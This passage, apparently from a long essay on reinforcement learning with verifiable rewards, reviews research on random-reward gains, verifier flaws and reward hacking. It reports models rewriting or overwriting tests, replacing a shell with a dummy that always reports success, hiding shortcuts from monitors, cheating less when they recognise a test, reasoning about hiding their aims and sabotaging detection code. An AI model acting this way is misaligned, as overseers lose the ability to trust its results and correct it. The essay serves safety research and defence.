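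Two further experiments suggest that the habit caused part of the gain. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The format reward also stopped helping when only answers without Python could earn it. The same opening sentence cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, which helps explain why noise did not help other model families, since they had no comparable habit worth reinforcing.

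It is less obvious how a coin toss could favor any habit. Under random rewards every answer's advantage averages zero, so upward and downward pushes should cancel. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping upsets the balance. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability ratio, as before, and $\mu$ the upward push that random rewards give on average, which without clipping an equal downward push would cancel. With clipping, the average net push on the token is proportional to

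$$\begin{cases}+\mu & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

Once a token's probability rises past the upper limit, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases, so the probability tends to fall back. Tokens that are already very likely never reach that limit, so clipping doesn't reverse their chance increases. Over many updates, the model would do more of what it already tended to do. In runs without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although results varied widely between runs.

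Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. In their runs with the same model, random rewards often improved scores without clipping, and scores could fall with clipping. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards, while a small bias from clipping can add up if it is always in the same direction.

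Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen family. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped random-reward training, then collapsed at around step 150. It made comparable gains with clipping. They propose that random marks do less damage to strong models. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct, random marking takes away on average

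$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

of the advantage that the correct answers should have received in total. With 16 answers the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the same expression gives the whole advantage the correct answers would get from perfect marking. On average, then, random rewards remove all the useful signal, and the model explains why strong models fluctuate less better than it explains why they improve.

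Memorization is another possible cause. Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), found substantial contamination of MATH-500 in Qwen's mathematical models, meaning that the training data had probably included test problems. Random rewards might then bring out remembered solutions. Lambert suspected that Qwen's developers had trained on the same questions with different numbers. That would fit Shao's observation that the model still performed well when the numbers in a problem changed, but stopped writing code when the story around the problem changed. Results from the distilled Llama do not rule out memorization, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs of contamination in both its base model and its teacher.

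### Starting scores that were too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a simpler objection. They examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared the scores reported for the models before training with official or standardized results. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly.

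A capable model can score badly because it puts its answer in a place the grading program does not check, runs out of tokens, or samples at an unsuitable temperature (the setting that controls how random its choices are). Training can fix these problems without improving the model's mathematics, and so can a better prompt. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is not always fair, because some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models did not get. But Shao's team had itself found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to prompts, and that even meaningless placeholder text sometimes raised its score before training considerably.

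A low starting score inflates every gain in the table by the same number of points, so it does not affect the 7.7-point difference between correct and random rewards. The claim that random rewards elicited mathematical reasoning is much less certain, because some of the 21.4-point gain may only reflect better formatting.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

If noise can raise a score, perhaps correct rewards also do little more than elicit what a model already knows. Researchers test this by giving the untrained model many attempts. The measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Lambert gives the usual estimate from $n$ attempts of which $c$ were correct:

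$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If a base model solves a problem in 2 of 100 attempts, its pass@1 is 2%, its pass@10 is 19% and its pass@50 is 75%. Training might raise pass@1 to 60%, which would matter a great deal to users, even though the base model could already find the answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) and found that base models already produced correct answers when allowed 128 or 1,024 attempts. This suggests that RLVR had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. With enough attempts even random text would contain the right answer, so they kept the number of attempts within practical limits, checked some of the mathematical reasoning by hand and included programming tasks, where lucky guesses are rarer.

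Researchers at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL*, also from 2025, that the training runs had been too short. After a much longer run on more varied tasks, their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved some problems that its starting model failed on every attempt. When Lambert announced the random-reward results, he accepted that much small-scale RLVR was partly about formatting, but he too expected larger runs to teach new behavior. He guessed, without firm evidence, that post-training took 1 to 3% of the compute for OpenAI's o1 and 10 to 30% for its successor o3. He also quoted Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who pointed out that reinforcement learning had taught programs to play Go and chess better than any human.

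Lambert's 2026 lecture left open whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or elicits ones it already has. Verma's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), based on runs with one or a few GPUs, has a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The evidence for elicitation is strongest for short runs like these, which are what most outside researchers can afford. Those researchers should expect to improve a model's reliability, and need pass@$k$ results at large $k$ before claiming that training added new abilities.

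### Passing the check without doing the task

Even when the model learns from the reward, it may learn the wrong thing. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. One way this happens is reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing what its designer wanted. Reward hacking requires a verifier that accepts wrong answers. A verifier can also reject right answers, such as those written in an unexpected notation, but the model can't exploit that error. It only learns more slowly or learns to avoid the notation.

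Suppose the only test for a Fibonacci function is that it must return 55 for the tenth number. A function that returns 55 for every input passes. Suppose also that the model attempts a real algorithm 70% of the time, returns the constant 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. Half of the real attempts have a bug and fail too. The average reward is then 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.49. A real attempt earns 0.5 on average, for an advantage of about +0.20, while the constant always earns 1, for an advantage of +1.22. Each use of the constant is therefore reinforced about six times as much as a real attempt. As the model returns the constant more often, the reward curve rises toward 1. If the function also had to return 13 for the seventh number, the constant would earn no reward.

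Lambert's lecture states that mathematics and code "give unambiguous rewards, avoiding the reward hacking problems of RLHF". They do avoid one important problem, because there is no learned reward model whose errors a policy could exploit. But they prevent reward hacking only as far as the check matches the goal. The two nearly match in mathematics when the goal is a correct final answer, and they often differ in code. The summary of Latent Space's podcast interview with Lambert, *The RLVR Revolution*, mentions models that get past unit tests by inserting "pass", a Python statement that does nothing, in place of working logic.

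*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how often wrong software repairs pass tests. Of 873 solutions from the training data of one coding model, 19.4% passed their tests but behaved differently from the correct repair in a case that the bug report described. In a sample of rewarded solutions from an NVIDIA data set, 2.3% were wrong. Code tests thus vary a lot in quality, and a developer can't assume that a rewarded solution is correct.

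### A controlled test of cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the number puzzle from TinyZero into a task where every cheat can be counted. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for its solution, and a second file with the test. It can rewrite both. It earns a reward for passing the test and a basic reward for format. A separate program checks the solution against the original puzzle, but the result is not used in training. A solution that passes the test but fails this check is a hack.

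The team trained eight open-weight models with GRPO. Six got better at the puzzle without learning to exploit the loophole, which was open throughout. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit it. The 3B model ended up doing so on about 60% of puzzles, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and finetuned them on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats. The team had kept them because it followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of puzzles, almost always by rewriting the test so that it returned "True". Its reward rose while its real success rate fell. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same data, hardly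 cheated. Whether a model finds a loophole therefore depends on the model and its earlier training as well as on the verifier.

A developer could block these cheats by keeping the test file out of the model's reach. That would not have helped in an experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), where a model exploited a verifier it had no access to. The models read descriptions of trains and had to write a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". A weak verifier checked only whether the output sorted the given trains correctly, so a plain list of the eastbound trains passed. A stricter one renamed the trains before checking, so a list failed but a correct rule still passed. The team trained two identical base models with the Olmo 3 training pipeline, one with each verifier. Only the model trained with the weak verifier used the shortcut,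 and it did so more often as training went on. The study covers a single kind of puzzle.

### Random errors and exploitable ones

In September 2026, Plesner and colleagues reported that training tolerates many verifier errors, which seems hard to reconcile with these experiments. On medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.45 after training with a cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, and 0.46 with the much more expensive Grok 4.20. However, they did not study which errors matter, and one result shows that the amount of error alone does not determine how well training works. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed about equally well with the strongest judges. Yet training with Gemma gave one of the best results, while Qwen3 8B finished below its starting score when it judged its own training.

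A little algebra shows why the kind of error matters. Suppose a verifier makes purely random mistakes, accepting a wrong answer with probability $a$ and rejecting a right one with probability $b$. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one $a$, a difference of

$$(1-b)-a=1-a-b$$

If both error rates are 20%, the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.6. Learning is slower, but right answers still get more reward on average, and the model can't raise its reward by changing how it writes its wrong answers.

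An exploitable error in the verifier always rewards the same kind of wrong answer. The average error rate may be tiny at first because the model rarely gives such answers. But each one earns the full reward, so training makes them more common and the error rate rises. An error rate measured before training may no longer hold once training has changed the model's answers.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds directly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to name the features that led a set of access rules to allow or block a request. An exact program could compute these features. The team trained the model for 150 steps against various flawed verifiers while the exact program scored every answer in the background.

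One flawed verifier checked whether the features named in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, but not whether any were unnecessary. The model learned to pad its explanations, naming eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With the exact reward, the true score rose to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Verifiers that misread features at random weakened learning but did not cause padding. Yet before training, the verifier with 30% random misreadings had ranked the worse of two explanations higher 31% of the time, compared with 21% for the verifier that the model exploited.

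A verifier that checked only the final decision failed in a third way. The model already got nearly every decision right, so all the answers in a group earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The experiment covers one narrow task. Padding did damage in all ten repeat runs, though the amount varied between set-ups.

### Controls for a small study

The easiest control is to measure the untrained model's score correctly. Researchers should use the prompt format, token limit and sampling settings that suit the model, include a few worked examples, and compare the result with the developer's own figure. Chandak and colleagues also ask for the trained weights and the individual answers, so that others can recheck the marking. The test set must also be large enough, because at 50% accuracy the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions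 and about 2 with 500. Verma saw a ranking of models change when an evaluation grew from 36 questions to 500.

Comparing a training run with one that uses random rewards but is otherwise identical shows how much of a gain can be attributed to the real reward. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this control, together with tests on several model families. Testing two sizes of Qwen is not enough, because they share much of their training data. Problems written after the models' training data cutoff help distinguish learning from memorization.

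To guard against reward hacking, a study needs a second check that is not used in training. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), even a complete training record can't replace this check, because all the record's evidence of correctness comes from the verifier. The second check can be unseen unit tests, a renamed version of the problem or a sample of outputs that people read. It also needs checking, since 61.9% of the extra tests that language models wrote in the audit of coding data failed on the correct repair. Researchers can also test the verifier on deliberately wrong answers before training starts, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does.

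These controls are affordable. Each run in *Spurious Rewards* took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours, which would cost about $230 at DeepScaleR's hourly GPU rate. Testing a correct and a random reward on three model families, running each combination three times, would take 18 runs and cost about $4,100, slightly less than it cost to train DeepScaleR.

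## Whether this research serves safety or capabilities

Small groups can study reward hacking for a few thousand dollars, and one reason to do so is that the results might make leading AI models safer. That argument has four premises:

1. Developers train leading models with RLVR or something close to it.
2. This training causes some of the models' misbehavior.
3. Outside researchers can reproduce the misbehavior in open models.
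4. What they learn there also holds for leading models.

The main objection is that published recipes, data and tools help every developer build more capable models.

### What reinforcement learning does to leading models

The first premise is almost certainly true. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual set-up for coding agents, in which training tasks come from real software repositories and the agent is rewarded for passing the test suite. Outsiders don't know what share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's training works this way.

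It is harder to show that the training causes misbehavior. The most direct evidence is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a pretrained model information about three ways to fool a test program, either in the prompt or by finetuning it on invented documents. One trick ends the program early with a code that signals success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training environments, where these tricks worked.

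The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. When the team asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable worked much better. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75 to 90%. The misalignment therefore seems to have come largely from learning to do something forbidden.

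Anthropic's experiment shows that realistic training tasks can have this effect. It gives less evidence of how often they do, because the team had described the tricks to the model beforehand. OpenAI found a weaker effect in two models described in an appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025): an o3-mini that exploited flawed rewards and a GPT-4o finetuned on examples of cheating. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona" became more active in the finetuned GPT-4o.

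Google observed a narrower effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the words the model used, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 = 45.9, against 11.2), while openly mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made the model less likely to mention its shortcuts.

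Gui tested finished models in an environment where the answers could not leak. On hard problems, nearly every leading model still searched for them. Some searched the repository's history for the official fix, then the stored data behind that history, then the rest of the file system. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but tests of finished models cannot separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of other training stages.

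Those stages matter. A Google DeepMind team argues in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* that supervised finetuning is a good place to intervene in how safely Gemini behaves. Cheating rates also vary widely between leading models. The security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, but developers can use it without producing a model that cheats often.

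### Reproducing the misbehavior in open models

Several groups have gotten open models to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, published three environments in which Qwen3-4B learns to cheat without hints or examples. In a coding task, the model can overwrite the function that runs the tests. In a medical task, half of the patients' questions suggest a wrong diagnosis, and agreeing with the patient earns half as much as agreeing with a physician's answer. In the third task, the model writes short biographies and can earn more by adding facts, including false ones. This reward includes a judging model's score, so the biography task is not strictly RLVR. The team ran each experiment ten times with the training data in different orders.

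*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports even more cheating. After reinforcement learning on coding problems with a loophole, Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9% when they could alter the grading program. Without that access, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes using GRPO to train seven open-weight models, including Qwen coding models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Its test program was vulnerable to the same three tricks as Anthropic's.

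*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of faulty verifier. The group found cheating harder to produce with reinforcement learning than it had expected. It also finetuned models on examples of cheating. Afterwards, GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar tricks more often whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked. Such finetuning helps researchers study what a cheating model does next, but it cannot show that reinforcement learning would have produced the cheating.

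Khalifa and colleagues used both stages and varied the share of cheating examples in a finetuning set of 2,000. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B settled at cheating on about 19% of puzzles when that share was 5%, and reached roughly 45 to 52% when it was 10% or 20%. In their main experiment, the cheating also spread from the number puzzle to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems.

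Outsiders have had much less success reproducing the broader misalignment. When researchers repeated Anthropic's experiment with Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models, all four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, even with an instruction not to use them. When the models learned about the tricks from invented documents instead, only the two Olmo models cheated. Misalignment appeared in some runs, mainly in a test where the model could frame a colleague, on which one Olmo 7B run reached 65%. The cause is uncertain, because the documents alone had made two of the models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen.

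Another experiment, without documents or hints, used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a more varied set of loopholes. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS replaced the computer's command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. But the training had almost no effect on the models' results in Anthropic's six misalignment tests. Both models can become broadly misaligned through supervised finetuning, so they are not immune to it. The third premise therefore holds for cheating, at least in some models, but so far has only weak support for the more alarming behavior Anthropic reported.

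### Tests of remedies

Wong and colleagues found that simple penalties for detected cheating mostly failed in their coding environment, because the model learned to cheat in ways the monitors missed. They compared these monitors with a simulated one that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. The simulated monitor did at least as well as real ones of similar or higher accuracy, because a model can't exploit random errors. Under this monitor, cheating earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, although honest attempts solved only about 35% of the problems. Adding easier problems also reduced cheating, perhaps because honest attempts then earn rewards more often. In some cases, the team used better-designed monitors to bring cheating in the other two environments down to the level seen before training.

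*From Rebound to Remedy* compares two ways of using a model's internal signals to reduce the reward for suspected cheating. Scaling the reward down worked better than subtracting a fixed amount. Scaling makes the largest reductions to cheating answers with high rewards, which influence training the most. In an environment without the loophole, neither method noticeably harmed the model's coding ability.

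Other remedies have given less consistent results. *SpecBench* (2026) tested a remedy called retrospection on coding agents. On Kernel-Bench, it lowered the average cheating rate of three models from 78.5% to about 60% in two settings and did not help in two others. On ALE-Bench, one version raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. The prompt that helped in Anthropic's experiment has not clearly worked in open models. In the replication with Olmo and GPT-OSS, prompts asking for cheating were associated with the highest average misalignment, though the margins of error were wide.

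### From small models to leading ones

The fourth premise has the least evidence behind it. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), Google DeepMind's alignment researchers write that progress on current models "has a good chance of directly transferring" to future systems that could speed up AI research. But they were comparing today's Gemini models with their successors, and going from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to Gemini is a much bigger step.

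Small and large models cheat in similar ways, since both alter tests or look for stored answers, but they may differ considerably in how often and when they cheat. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt added that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, a low score on a cheating test may partly reflect a model's recognition of the test, and experiments on models without that ability would miss the problem.

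Even direct tests of leading models give conflicting results. Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). On the unfinished benchmark that peralice used, Opus 5.5 cheated roughly 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 roughly 10%. A single cheating rate from a small open model is therefore a poor predictor of how a leading model will behave.

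### The capabilities objection

Much of this work could also help someone build a stronger model. The GRPO algorithm, for example, spread widely among developers after DeepSeek published it. Public code such as Open Instruct saves developers months of engineering, whether or not they care about safety. Anyone who downloads a good set of checkable problems can use it to train a model.

Open research may add little to the capabilities of the leading laboratories, which are already ahead. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, refers to a "consistent capability gap" between open and closed models. Published methods are most useful to developers who are behind, because they can skip the experiments that produced them. These developers may catch up in capabilities without also catching up in preventing cheating. In Gray Swan's tests, InternetUA reports, open-weight models from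 Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most often, although Gemini 3.8 Flash and the closed model Grok 4.7 cheated more.

The reply that small open experiments are too far behind to affect capabilities also makes the safety argument harder to defend, because they may then be too far behind to affect safety as well.

A defender can answer that new algorithms and reports of failures need different evidence. A new algorithm is useful to a leading laboratory only if it beats the laboratory's own methods at full scale, and Meta's scaling study showed that rankings can reverse with more compute. A failure can be worth knowing about even if it occurs in one small model. Wong's results give a developer planning a simple penalty for cheating a reason to check whether its own model learns to get around the monitor. The developer need not assume that its model would cheat as often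 as the small one.

This answer works well for demonstrations of failure and for measuring tools, but less well for remedies, which, like algorithms, have to keep working at scale. Remedies can also improve capabilities. After Phi-4-mini learned to cheat, it solved almost nothing without cheating, so a developer who could prevent the cheating would get a model that programs better from the same faulty environment.

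### Restricting open models

All the open experiments depend on models that researchers can download and retrain. In July 2026, Lambert warned that the United States might soon ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models well above the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He thought a ban would be a serious mistake. He wrote that open models "increase safety by broad access and understanding" and that a ban in one country would do little to stop criminals from getting a model that stayed legal elsewhere.

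Yoav Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own, but he also presents the opposing case well. The safeguards on closed models can fail, but he compares an open model to a pistol left on a table and a closed one to a pistol locked in a cabinet. He adds that regulators may find it easier to certify a few large companies, and that victims have someone to hold liable when a company's model breaks into their systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* supports acting in advance against a takeover by superintelligent AI, because waiting for a warning could be fatal, but not against criminals who use open models for hacking.

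A ban at the level Lambert described would leave most RLVR research unaffected, since Qwen3-4B and the other small models in these experiments are far below that level. It would be a bigger obstacle for researchers testing whether results from small models still hold near the frontier. The most capable open models are the best ones for those tests, but their misuse would also do the most damage.

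### Choosing a project

Suppose a student with a few thousand dollars is choosing between a new training algorithm, a measurement of cheating and a remedy for it.

An algorithm that raises mathematics scores has the weakest case for helping safety. It doesn't address any misbehavior, and if it works, every developer can use it. At this scale it will probably have little effect on safety or capabilities, because so many reported gains come from formatting or from starting scores that were too low. Better reasoning might make later safety experiments possible, but so might almost any improvement in training.

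Measuring how often models exploit a faulty check has a stronger claim to serving safety. The student can test leading models directly, so the result does not have to carry over from small ones. *SpecBench* reports that GPT-5.1-Codex cheated at a rate of 70.5% on Kernel-Bench and Claude Opus 4.5 at 84.0%, and that the gap between measured and real performance widened as agents took more steps. Developers can use such results to repair their checks, which may also make their training more effective. Publishing records of the cheating is risky, however, because Khalifa's experiments showed that even a few in finetuning data can prime a model to cheat. Anyone who releases them should label them clearly and ask developers to keep them out of training data.

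A remedy could do more good than a measurement, but it needs more evidence. It has to reduce cheating in repeated runs without reducing honest performance, and then do the same in an environment that wasn't used to develop it. Wong's project shows that a small budget can pay for this work. An early stage cost $7,909, including $7,025 for renting GPUs, according to Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*. MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, reports that models trained with the project's best remedies performed nearly as well as models trained without the loophole.

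Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, called it exciting because it compared many ideas for changing how reinforcement learning generalizes. Another researcher wrote on the same Manifund page that the code replicates and makes experiments faster. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers look for projects likely to generalize to future systems, then work with the Gemini teams to put them into production. A student usually cannot arrange for a remedy to be used in production, but can publish the environment and code so a laboratory can try it on its own models.
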